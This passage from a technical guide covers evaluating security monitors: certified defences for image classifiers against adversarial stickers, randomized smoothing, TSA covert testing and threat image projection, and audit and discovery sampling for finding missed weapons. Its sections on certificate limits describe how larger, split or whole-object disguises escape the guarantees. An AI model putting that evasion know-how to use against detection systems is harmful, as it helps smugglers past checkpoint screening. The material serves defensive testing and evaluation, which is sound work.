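To see why this condition is enough, suppose an image meets it and an attacker then adds a sticker. The mask that covers the sticker produces the same picture as it would have without the sticker, so its answer is correct. Step 1 can't return a wrong answer, because at least one of the 36 answers is right. Step 2 can't either, because one of the second masks always covers the sticker, so they can't all agree on a wrong answer. Step 3 could return a wrong answer only if the correct one were in the minority, but then step 2 would already have returned the correct answer, because the mask over the sticker gives it with every second mask.

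### When a mask hides the target

A single wrong answer among the 666 pairs is enough to deny a certificate. On German traffic signs, Saxena and colleagues found that a normally trained network with this defence read 96.1% of unaltered signs correctly, but its certified accuracy was 4.8%. Tests on a smaller network showed that the low score came from masks covering the centre. Each of the four central masks caused errors on 50–59% of signs, compared with about 3% for a mask at the border. The smaller network certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, since 30, 50 and 80 look the same with the digits covered.

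The researchers then trained the larger network on signs with pairs of masks over them. Its certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, while its accuracy on unaltered signs fell to 93.7%. They also attacked it with a sticker computed for each image, and it classified 85.7% of the images correctly. On these images, its accuracy against the best possible sticker of that size must therefore lie between 60.0% and 85.7%. The stickers were designed to fool the network without its defence, so an attack that also targeted the defence would probably lower the upper figure.

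The proof applies to each certified image, but the 60.0% is an estimate from 2,000 test images. The 95% lower bound for similar signs is about 58%.

Detection of partly hidden objects should be especially hard to certify. If a laptop already covers most of a knife, one mask may hide the rest. Testers should therefore group objects into ranges by the fraction of the object that is visible, and report a certified detection rate for each range.

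### Results on ImageNet and the cost of computing them

Researchers usually compare these methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. The table gives results for images 224 pixels wide. The PatchCleanser figures come from its original paper, and Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the last three methods in *MRCert*.

| Method | Accuracy without a sticker | Certified accuracy, 16-pixel sticker | Certified accuracy, 32-pixel sticker (2% of the image) |
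|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | – | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| VOT | 71.4% | 50.9% | 41.2% |

*PatchCURE* (2023) was partly meant to speed up computation, and MRCert adds another kind of guarantee, so neither was designed only to raise these figures. VOT, which counts votes over partial views of the image, loses about 10 points of ordinary accuracy.

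*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher certified accuracy of 75.5% for a 2% sticker, with 84.5% accuracy on unaltered images, from a single round of masking. It also cites 64.9% for an earlier method that trains the classifier on masked images. Its proofs show that enough masks cover the sticker, but not that its voting rule then finds the right answer. In the main test, exactly six masks cover any sticker. When the answers disagree, the rule returns an answer that appears exactly six times, or the majority answer if there is none. If a sticker made one extra masked copy give the right answer, that answer would appear seven times, and the rule could then return the majority answer, which the attacker might control. The 75.5% is therefore not yet the same kind of guarantee as PatchCleanser's 62.1%, and proven certified accuracy for a 2% sticker seems to have risen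 little since 2021.

According to Zhou and colleagues, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images on one graphics processor takes 34 hours with MRCert and 38–40 hours with PatchCleanser, or two to three seconds per image. Everyday use is faster because most images don't need every pair of masks. PatchCleanser took 0.67 seconds per image in Xiang and colleagues' tests. At that speed, a checkpoint with 10,000 bags a day would need less than two hours of computing, but live video at 25 frames per second would need about 17 such processors. Using fewer and larger masks cut the time to 0.08 seconds per image but lowered certified accuracy from 62% to 44%.

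### Certifying an input that someone has already altered

To certify a result, PatchCleanser needs the unaltered image and the right answer, which a tester has in a laboratory. At a checkpoint, a disguised pistol already has the sticker on it when it is scanned, so PatchCleanser can still recover the right answer but can't certify that scan.

Zhou and colleagues prove that earlier masking methods can never certify an altered image if the original had a certificate and the sticker fools the plain classifier. Masking the sticker restores the right answer, but a certificate requires that answer to match the classifier's answer for the whole image, which is wrong. MRCert solves this by checking combinations of up to four masks. In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs with 16-pixel stickers, MRCert correctly classified and certified 35.1% of the photographs that the plain classifier got wrong, while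 PatchCURE certified none of them.

An operator could have a person check every uncertified bag, but there might be many of them. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, up to about four in ten would lack a certificate. A certificate also proves only that a limited alteration would not change the monitor's answer. If the monitor mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer even without a sticker, it may certify the wrong answer.

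### Object detectors

A monitor that only has to avoid misses can use a simpler rule and flag an image if the model flags any masked copy of it. Suppose the model flags all 36 masked copies of a pistol scan. One of the masks will cover any sticker a smuggler adds, leaving a copy that the model already flags. But each harmless bag has 36 chances to raise a false alarm. If the model flags 1% of harmless copies, the false-alarm rate per bag is 1% when a bag's copies all give the same result and about 30% when their results are independent.

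*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar idea to detectors that draw boxes around objects. The program divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines and hides each side of every line in turn, which gives 120 masked copies. Some copies hide the whole sticker but leave part of the object visible. The program then merges the boxes from all the copies.

The table shows certified detection rates for two detectors on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. The sticker was a square covering 1% of the image. The threshold was set so that the detectors found 80% of objects when no sticker was present.

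| Position of the sticker | YOLOR | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 68.0% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 55.2% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 22.5% |

The last row is the most relevant to someone who wears or carries a disguise. Even these figures are lenient, because they count a box with the right label as a hit if it overlaps any part of the object. The defence lowered average precision on unaltered images by only about 1 point. With eight graphics processors and other improvements, it could process 25 images per second.

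In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, ObjectSeeker scored below the best uncertified defences. They add that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of stickers. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that methods for formally verifying a detector's boxes do not yet work for large models.

### Randomized smoothing

Masking suits stickers, while randomized smoothing protects against faint changes spread over the whole input. *RRISE* (2026) credits the standard version to Cohen and colleagues in 2019. The program makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every value in each copy, and classifies them all. The most frequent answer wins. The tester then calculates a lower confidence bound *p* on the winning answer's share of the votes. If *p* is above one half, no alteration smaller than the following radius can change the answer:

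radius = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a share *p* of the standard normal distribution lies. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

The formula works because an alteration shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, an alteration of size *r* reduces the winning share from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*), where Φ is the normal distribution function. In the example, an alteration of size 0.3 can reduce the share from 90% to 75%, and one of size 0.64 can reduce it to 50%, at which point another answer may win.

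A large radius requires many copies. If 1,000 copies all give the same answer, the 95% lower bound is 99.7% and the radius is 1.37. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is still only about 2.0. *RRISE* reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each took over 1,500 hours on graphics processors, or nearly two minutes per image.

The method works with any classifier in principle, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that useful certificates usually require a model trained on noisy inputs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes another option, which is to remove the noise before classification. More noise can increase the radius but also lowers ordinary accuracy, a trade-off that *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) describes for gas sensors.

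A radius of 0.64 is tiny for a photograph. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly across the image would alter each value by less than half of one of the usual 255 brightness steps. A sticker 32 pixels wide and high that changes each value it covers by 0.5 produces a total change of about 28, or 43 times the radius. This kind of certificate is therefore useful against subtle tampering with a file or sensor feed, but not against printed patterns. Certified accuracy for smoothing should always be reported with the radius, since it counts only correct answers whose certified radius is at least that large.

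### What lies outside the limit

A masking certificate doesn't cover stickers larger than the masks allow for. PatchCleanser can use bigger masks, but they hide more of the object. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 46.1% for a 64-pixel sticker and 20.5% for a 112-pixel one, which covers a quarter of the image. The limit applies to the sticker's size in the image, not its physical size. A sticker that is 32 pixels wide when its wearer stands 4 metres from the camera is about 64 pixels wide at 2 metres.

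Dividing the same area between two stickers also helps the attacker. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy was 63.2% against one sticker covering 2% of the image and 45.8% against two stickers covering 1% each, even with masks designed for two stickers.

The guarantee also excludes camouflage over a whole object, because any mask that covered the camouflage would also cover the object. If someone blocks the camera, the object isn't visible in any masked copy, so an operator needs a separate alarm for blocked cameras.

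The certified share can also vary a lot with the kind of image. PatchCleanser certified 96.4% of ordinary photographs of ten easily distinguished objects against a sticker covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% on the full ImageNet collection and 4.8% on traffic signs before the special training. Checkpoint operators would have to measure the share on their own scans.

Defenders of certificates reply that a certificate holds against every attack within its limit, including attacks not yet invented. Defences that have only been shown to withstand known attacks don't offer this. PatchCleanser's 62.1% still holds for the same model, images and sticker size, however much attacks have improved since 2021. But a smuggler can choose a disguise that the certificate doesn't cover. A certificate gives a guaranteed minimum for only one of the listed attack types, so the others still need attack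 tests.

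## Covert tests and planted targets

Attack tests and certificates assess a monitor in a laboratory, but an airport also needs to know how often the monitor catches weapons in service, with ordinary passengers and staff. Real smuggling attempts are too rare to measure this. If smugglers brought one pistol a year through an airport, collecting even the 29 trials needed to support a 90% detection rate would take 29 years. Nobody searches the bags that the monitor lets pass, so the airport's log would list only the pistols it caught, and the detection rate calculated from the log would be 100% whatever the true rate was.

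Airports therefore use planted tests, which place a known target in the monitor's normal workload. The tester knows how many targets went in and can count the misses. In a covert test, an undercover tester carries a real or simulated weapon through the checkpoint. In threat image projection, software adds a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag.

### Designing a covert test

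The tester starts with a list of scenarios, each specifying an item, a hiding place and a route through the checkpoint. Each scenario needs its own detection rate, as each attack type does, because a smuggler can choose the one with the lowest rate.

Choosing which attacks to test is difficult. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees passenger screening at US airports, had two offices running covert tests, Inspection and Security Operations. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed both in *Aviation Security* (2019). It compared Security Operations' 30 scenarios for 2017 with TSA's own risk assessment. The assessment described 20 possible attacks through the dedicated lanes for pre-approved passengers, who could keep their shoes on and their laptops packed, but only one of the 30 scenarios used those lanes.

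Inspection chose scenarios using current intelligence about threats, but its officials told GAO that they generally wouldn't test weaknesses that were already well known. Leaving those out makes sense if the aim is to discover new weaknesses, but it also means the lowest detection rate in the results may be higher than the lowest rate a smuggler could find.

Next, the tester draws sites and times at random. Tests at convenient airports only measure those airports, and the staff there may start to recognise the testers. The draw can include more tests at some kinds of site than others, as long as the tester corrects for it afterwards. If *w* is a group's share of all passengers, the rate for the whole system is

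Σ *w* × (hits / tests), summed over the groups of sites

Suppose large airports handle 70% of passengers and small ones 30%, and the tester runs 150 tests in each group. The large airports catch 120 (80%) and the small ones 90 (60%). Pooling all 300 tests gives a detection rate of 70%, but weighting the two groups by their share of passengers gives 74%, with a standard error of about 2.6 points if the tests are independent. Ten tests at one checkpoint on one morning share the same machine and shift, so they are not independent, and it is better to spread them out.

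The 74% detection rate applies to smugglers who fly from wherever they live. A smuggler who can choose the airport faces a rate of 60%, or lower if some small airports perform worse than others.

The staff must not know that a test is under way. Inspection's teams, which GAO observed, did not tell the airport's security director until just before they began. They tested several checkpoints at once and left after one round, because they had no reliable way to stop news of a test from spreading. Testers also had detailed cover stories about the purpose of their trip.

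Finally, the tester records the stage at which the checkpoint missed each target. Here are hypothetical results for 100 pistols at a checkpoint where staff look only at the bags that the monitor flags:

| Stage | Pistols that reach it | Handled correctly | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags the bag | 100 | 88 | 88% |
| An operator orders a search | 88 | 70 | 80% |
| A searcher finds the pistol | 70 | 64 | 91% |

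The checkpoint catches 64% of the pistols. Half of the 36 misses happen when an operator dismisses a correct alarm, so better software alone would not fix the problem. When the monitor misses a pistol, the tester should also save the image and the score, which show whether a lower threshold would have caught it.

Recording where a test failed is easier than recording why. Security Operations asked its testers to attribute each failed test to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or a failure to take the procedure seriously enough. For most of the failures GAO observed, testers chose the same cause, explaining that they did so by default after ruling out the other two.

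The tester should also decide before the first test which results to exclude, because a tester who sets these rules afterwards can drop embarrassing results. Inspection, for example, excluded any test of a screener who had already faced the same item.

### The record at American airports

According to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*, auditors from the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General got weapons and fake explosives past TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 covert attempts, a result leaked to ABC News in 2015. The detection rate was 4%, with a 95% upper bound of about 11% if the attempts were independent, so bad luck can't explain the result. But a single total doesn't show which items got through most easily or which stage failed. After further covert tests, DHS OIG (2017) reported weaknesses in the screeners, equipment and procedures, but kept the detailed results secret.

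When a contractor repeated TSA's own tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local TSA staff ran the tests. GAO reported in 2016 that TSA had concluded its earlier detection rates were probably too high. Part of the problem was finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise, which officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said was difficult. Some airports used government employees, who may not look or behave like ordinary travellers.

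According to Defense Daily, TSA officials compromised one of the inspector general's tests of airport access controls by giving a warning that disclosed the testers' methods and described one of the testers.

For the 2019 review, GAO auditors watched 26 covert tests at five airports, 4 by Inspection and 22 by Security Operations. Inspection had redesigned its tests in 2016. It recruited experts in statistics and engineering, chose airports at random from different regions and sizes, and required a confidence interval with every detection rate. For one scenario, it ran 280 tests at larger airports to see whether certain explosive devices could get through in carry-on bags. GAO judged that the new process produced good information.

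Security Operations sent teams from headquarters to repeat some of the scenarios that local teams were running. GAO analysed about 15,600 of the office's tests from October 2016 to March 2018. In each of the three six-month periods, the headquarters teams measured lower detection rates at checkpoints than the local teams did, and the gap exceeded the limit TSA had set for reliable results. For checked baggage, the gap was within the limit.

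In the tests that the auditors watched, screeners passed every local test but failed many of those run from headquarters, perhaps because they could tell when a local test was under way. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener told the auditors that staff often knew about a test because the airport always used the same bag. Such clues may not explain the whole gap, since about 80 local teams packed their own test bags and some bags were probably easier than others. Still, having outsiders repeat a sample of the tests is a good way to detect a problem.

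According to the follow-up published with GAO's *Aviation Security*, TSA then reviewed its programme and found that neither set of results was reliable enough for national analysis. In March 2020 it introduced a process called Index Testing, which tracks detection rates for certain items over time at selected airports.

TSA was slow to fix weaknesses even after measurements improved. It created a process for fixing them in 2015, but by September 2018 it had formally resolved none of the nine that Inspection had submitted. TSA sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. Johnson (2019) told a House committee in *Aviation Security* that eight of the nine were still open after 13 to 39 months. TSA had closed the other after two years because a policy change addressed it. By June 2019, the agency had set deadlines for the main steps in the process.

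In 2026, a dispute arose over who may see the results of covert tests. The Department of Homeland Security had begun letting passengers keep their shoes on in July 2025. The inspector general ran covert tests and concluded that TSA's scanners could not screen shoes effectively, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026). According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. Kristi Noem, then the secretary, testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations. In March 2026, the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence of this, although the 90-day deadline for a response had passed.

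The department replied that it was confident in its security and that TSA had run over 1,000 tests with undercover attackers in the past year, according to CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*. The number of tests is not reassuring without the detection rate. Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, defended the policy at a House hearing in November and said the agency had never put travellers at risk (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*).

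Outsiders can't settle the matter while the results are secret. Keeping the results from smugglers makes sense, but withholding them from the agency that operates the scanners defeats the purpose of the test.

### Threat image projection

Covert tests are slow, and each one needs a person, an item and a cover story. Threat image projection takes much less effort. Software inserts pictures of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray images of 1–4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a test. If it was, the screener checks the bag's image again with the inserted picture removed. This frequent practice is also meant to reduce missed weapons, because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

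The software can collect a huge number of trials. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of them from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of chance. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long should have a reliability of

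*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The data followed this formula. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average detection rate was below 90%, because screeners' scores hardly differ when almost all of them detect almost every target. Buser and colleagues cite advice to aim for at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. By the formula, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 images and 0.9 takes about 390. The airport inserted a weapon into 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to inspect about 3,400 bags to see 100 test images and about 13,000 to see 390.

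A reliable score could still measure the wrong skill, such as spotting fake images. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores of 474 of the screeners with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, and found that the scores predicted the results. This is useful support, because an earlier study by other researchers had found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. The new result justifies using the scores to compare screeners, but a screener who catches 88% of inserted weapons would not necessarily catch 88% of real ones.

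One reason for doubt is that some of the test images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners at a European airport rate a random sample of 600 test images. The screeners saw artefacts in 24% of the images and unrealistic scenes in 26%. At least one problem affected 34%, so about 16% had both.

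An artefact is a flaw left by the software. A bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or float at an angle above a flat laptop. The colour or sharpness of the weapon may also not match the rest of the bag. Screeners who notice the flaw can press the button without recognising the weapon, which makes the measured detection rate too high. Worse, they may get used to looking for flaws, which images of real weapons don't have.

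In an unrealistic scene, the weapon may look genuine but lie where no attacker would put it, as when a gun sits on top of a small purse. This also tends to raise the detection rate, because the weapon is in plain view. An odd position could instead lower the rate if the software put the weapon behind something dense.

The airport's average detection rate for inserted weapons was about 88%. If screeners caught all of the 34% of images with a problem, they caught (88 − 34) / 66, or 82%, of the others. The problems therefore raised the average by at most about 6 points compared with realistic images. But even the realistic images show weapons in random positions, and a smuggler who chooses the position carefully could evade detection much more often.

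Some systems use pictures of whole bags that really contained a weapon. These pictures avoid most artefacts, and testers can remove any that look wrong. Testers can also insert pictures of whole bags without weapons to measure false alarms.

### Planting targets for a learned monitor

Covert physical tests and threat image projection both work for monitors that score images automatically. In threat image projection, the software must add the weapon to the image before the monitor scores it. Otherwise, the test measures only the performance of the person at the screen. Projection also bypasses the scanner, so only a physical test can reveal a worn-out detector or a badly placed camera.

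Other kinds of monitor need other targets. In the National Physical Laboratory's street test of face recognition, actors and police cadets walked past the cameras as stand-ins for wanted people, though the test wasn't secret. Police could test a gunshot detector by firing blanks at randomly chosen places and times, though blanks may sound different from live rounds. To test a drone that inspects bridges, engineers could attach steel plates with known cracks to a bridge, since they can't crack the bridge itself.

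The people around an AI monitor shouldn't know when it will be tested. Advance notice doesn't change the monitor's scores, but an operator or vendor could lower the threshold for the week of the test. That would raise the false-alarm rate, so a tester can check for it by comparing the rate on test days with the rate on other days.

Planted targets must also be excluded when calculating precision. At the checkpoint with 10,000 bags a day and 10 real targets, planting weapons in another 290 bags would add 261 hits at a detection rate of 90%. Measured precision would rise from 8% to 74%, although the monitor would be no better at finding real targets.

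A learned monitor may respond to artefacts that people cannot see, such as a slight change in noise along the edge of the inserted weapon. Testers can check for this by inserting harmless objects in the same way. If the monitor flags 3% of the bags in which someone really packed a hair dryer and 20% of the bags with an inserted one, it is reacting to the insertion.

The problem is most serious when developers trained the monitor on the same image library that the airport uses to test it. The libraries that Buser and colleagues describe have about 1,000 images each, with four views of every item, so each contains about 250 weapons. If the developers set aside a random fifth of the images for testing, the chance that a test image's three other views also land in the test set is about 0.2³, or 0.8%. More than 99% of the test images therefore show a weapon that also appears in the training set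 from another angle. The developers should split the library by weapon instead of by image.

Even a correct split leaves a second problem. If every training image with a weapon came from the insertion software and every image without one was untouched, the monitor could learn to detect the software. Inserting harmless objects into some of the training images would weaken that shortcut. A tester can measure the two problems separately, as in these hypothetical results:

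| Test target | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Pistol from the training library, inserted by software | 97% |
| New pistol, inserted by software | 90% |
| Pistol from the training library, packed in a real bag | 81% |
| New pistol, packed in a real bag | 72% |

Familiar pistols raise the detection rate by 7 to 9 points, and insertion raises it by 16 to 18. The airport would record a 97% detection rate in its daily statistics while detecting 72% of smugglers' pistols.

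European governments share a laboratory test for this kind of software. The European Civil Aviation Conference, an intergovernmental body, evaluates airport security equipment by common methods, which now cover what it calls automated prohibited items detection systems. This lets airports in different countries compare products on the same terms. The detailed method and pass marks are confidential, which makes it harder for developers to train their software on the test but also means outsiders can't judge how varied or well hidden the items are. A pass applies only to the software version and X-ray machine tested, so an airport that changes either, or has unusual baggage, still needs its own planted tests.

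### How much the testers should know

An operator with a poor result may object that the testers had an unfair advantage. Testers may know the procedures and the scanner's weak points, and they don't risk prison if they are caught. A real smuggler may get only one attempt and may look nervous.

This argument is weak for the most famous result. The inspector general told Congress that the auditors who got through 67 times in 2015 had no specialised background or training, though they may have learned something about screening from their work. Testers also have the disadvantage that they rarely get months to prepare a single attempt, and Zenko points out that those who feel a professional bond with the screeners may unconsciously want them to succeed.

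The usual reply to the objection is that a test should show what a capable opponent could do. That is right when a single miss could bring down an aircraft, but less convincing for a nightclub checking for pocket knives, where most people who carry one have probably given the scanner little thought. A detection rate from expert testers would poorly predict how many knives get into the club.

Testers can use two teams to measure detection with and without inside knowledge. One team could work only from public information, while the other gets the manuals, the scanner's model number and time to practise. If the monitor catches 85% of the first team's items and 40% of the second's, the airport depends heavily on secrecy, and a leak could lower its detection rate by 45 percentage points. For explosives, the lower figure is the safer basis for planning, since attackers can share whatever works.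 Even the second team can only plant disguises it has thought of, so finding others requires checking real traffic.

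## Finding misses by audit sampling

Checking real traffic means searching some of the bags that the monitor let pass. Most operators check only the alarms, so their logs show a detection rate of 100% whatever the true rate is. At the checkpoint with 10,000 objects a day, staff record the 9 weapons they catch but don't find out about the one they miss.

Medical researchers call this error "verification bias". It arises when the chance that someone checks a case depends on the result of the test under study. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, report that it still frequently affects studies of diagnostic tests.

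In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate verification bias with an invented cancer screening programme. Most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, which shows whether they have cancer, but few of those with a normal scan do.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
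| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only one in ten patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so the 5 missed cancers represent about 50. The 50 detected cancers represent about 67, because a quarter of the patients with an abnormal scan had no biopsy. The corrected detection rate is 67 / (67 + 50), or 57%. Correcting for the missing biopsies also lowers the false-alarm rate, from 42% to 9%.

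According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, precision (the share of positive results that are correct) stays unbiased if the decision to check depends only on the test result. At a checkpoint, this holds if staff open every flagged bag or a random selection of them. If they skip the flagged bags that look harmless, the measured precision will be too high.

For a monitor whose operator checks every alarm and a random sample of the unflagged stream, the corrected estimate is

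detection rate = *A* / (*A* + *U* × *m* / *n*)

where *A* is the number of targets among the alarms, *U* is the number of unflagged inputs, *n* is the number of those that staff check, and *m* is the number of misses they find.

### What 3,000 clean searches prove

Suppose the checkpoint's staff search 100 randomly chosen unflagged bags a day for 30 days and find no weapons in the 3,000 bags. The formula gives a detection rate of 100%, but the 95% upper bound on the share of unflagged bags with a weapon is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%. The monitor lets about 9,890 bags pass each day, so as many as 10 of them could contain a weapon. With 9 catches a day, the detection rate could be as low as 9 / (9 + 10), or about 47%.

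A monitor that catches 90% of weapons has a 74% chance of producing this clean result. If the staff had found a single weapon, the estimate would have dropped from 100% to 73%, because one miss in 3,000 bags corresponds to 3.3 misses a day. To raise the lower bound to 90%, the staff would have to search nearly 30,000 bags without finding a weapon.

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published medical research. One study of a cervical cancer test found no misses and reported a corrected detection rate of 100%, but a single miss would have lowered the rate to 70%. A heart disease study found 32 misses, and its detection rate of 65% would have changed only to 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40. The number of misses found therefore matters more than the number of cases checked. An auditor who has found no misses should report the bound instead of the estimate.

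The estimated detection rate also depends on how well searchers check the bags. If they overlook a fifth of the weapons in flagged and unflagged bags alike, the errors cancel out in the formula. But a weapon that the monitor missed is probably better hidden, so searchers may overlook it more often. If they do, the estimate will be too high.

Using a weaker check for unflagged bags distorts the results even more. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that accuracy is overestimated when positive results are verified with a better reference test than negative results. An airport would make this mistake if staff searched the flagged bags by hand but only looked again at the X-ray images of the others. An unflagged bag containing a pistol that is invisible in the image would then be counted as a correct rejection.

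### Searching doubtful bags more often

Random searches find few misses because most unflagged bags are obviously harmless. The auditor can use the monitor's score to direct searches towards the doubtful ones. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the stream into groups, called strata, and draws a set number of inputs from each. In importance sampling, the auditor gives each input its own chance of selection, with higher chances for inputs more likely to be errors.

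Either way, the auditor must weight each miss by the inverse of the bag's chance of selection. A bag with a 1 in 80 chance counts as 80 bags if the auditor selects it and as none otherwise, so on average it counts once. Without the weights, the audit would overestimate the number of misses, because the auditor samples most heavily where misses are most common.

The hypothetical plan below keeps the 100 searches a day but spreads them unevenly. The last column shows where the monitor's 30 misses a month are, which the auditor doesn't know.

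| Score | Unflagged bags a day | Searches a day | Weight of each miss | True misses a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 400 | 50 | 8 | 24 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 25 | 80 | 5 |
| Low | 7,500 | 25 | 300 | 1 |

The searches find about 3 misses a month on average, compared with 0.3 for the same number of purely random searches. The standard error of the monthly total falls from 54 misses to 29. Random sampling would need 3.4 times as many searches to reach the same standard error.

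Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined the two methods. They divided the items into strata and allocated checks to each stratum in proportion to its size. Within each stratum, an item's chance of being drawn depended on a score, such as how uncertain the model was about it. They tested the combination on six datasets with known true labels, repeating each simulated audit hundreds of times.

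The largest dataset came from an industrial system that had judged 342,035 items with an error rate of 0.44%. With 500 checks, the combined method reduced mean squared error by a factor of 6.3 compared with random sampling, which would have needed about 3,200 checks for the same precision. Stratification alone reduced it by a factor of 2.6, and importance sampling alone by a factor of 4.2. On images of handwritten digits, where the model was wrong 1% of the time, the combined method reduced it by a factor of about 9.

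These two datasets had the lowest error rates, which is encouraging for monitors with rare misses. On three of the others, the gain was only about 1.4 to 1.7 times. The gain depends on whether the scores indicate where the errors are. On a breast-cancer dataset, the scores were a poor guide, and importance sampling alone did no better than random sampling.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro counted errors of every kind, while an auditor of the unflagged stream looks only for misses. At the checkpoint, misses occur in about 1 in 10,000 unflagged bags. Errors in the industrial data were more than 40 times as common. Also, nobody in the experiments was trying to fool the models.

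### Why low-scoring inputs need checks too

A successful disguise makes a weapon look harmless to the monitor, so the bag may score as low as one full of clothes. An auditor who skips the 7,500 bags with low scores because ordinary misses are so rare among them could therefore overlook disguised weapons.

If smugglers find such a disguise and use it to send ten more pistols through each day, the true detection rate falls from 90% to 45%. If the auditor never searches low-scoring bags, the audit's estimate will stay at about 90%, however long the audit runs. With 25 searches a day among those bags, the auditor will find on average one of the 300 disguised pistols a month, with a 63% chance of finding at least one. Each find adds 300 misses to the estimate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also require every item to have some chance of being selected, because otherwise the weighted total can be biased.

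The uneven plan also provides a weaker guarantee against disguised objects than purely random searches. If its 750 monthly searches of low-scoring bags find nothing, those bags could still contain up to 30 misses a day. Random sampling would have put about 2,270 searches there and lowered the limit to 10. The auditor has to choose between a precise estimate of ordinary misses and a better chance of discovering a new disguise. Where smugglers are the main worry, low-scoring bags should get more of the searches than is most efficient for estimating ordinary misses.

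### Discovery sampling

Sometimes a single find is enough to justify an investigation. Inspectors who discover that one container in a nuclear store is missing its contents don't first need a precise estimate of how many others are too. Financial auditors use discovery sampling for this kind of problem. AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* describes it as a way to find out whether an error that should be rare occurs at least once.

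Suppose someone has altered *r* of *N* items, and an inspector checks *n* of them at random. The check recognises an altered item with probability *p*. Each altered item has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − *np*/*N*. Treating the *r* items as independent gives

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − *np*/*N*)^*r*

To find the sample size for a chosen probability of missing all of them, β, the inspector rearranges this:

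*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*r*)) / *p*

If 10 of 1,000 items are altered and the audit needs a 95% chance of finding at least one, β is 0.05 and *n* is 259, assuming the check is perfect. If the check recognises only 80% of altered items, *n* rises to 324. The required sample size depends heavily on how many items the opponent has altered.

| Altered items among 1,000 | Sample with perfect checks | Sample with *p* = 0.8 |
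|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | impossible |
| 2 | 777 | 971 |
| 5 | 451 | 564 |
| 10 | 259 | 324 |
| 50 | 59 | 73 |

With one altered item and *p* = 0.8, even checking everything gives only an 80% chance of finding it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the version of the formula for perfect checks to decide how many items its inspectors should verify. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr of the IAEA, compares the formula with an exact calculation. In cases relevant to nuclear inspection, the exact sample was at most three items smaller. For 10 altered items among 1,000, the exact calculation gives a sample of 258 and the formula gives 259.

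Inspectors calculate *r* from the amount of material a diverter would need. If the amount of concern is 8 kg and each container holds 0.8 kg, a diverter who empties containers completely needs at least 10. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines the case where containers hold different amounts. If the diverter can pick eight that hold 1 kg each, *r* drops to 8 and the inspector needs 313 perfect checks for the same 95% chance of detection.

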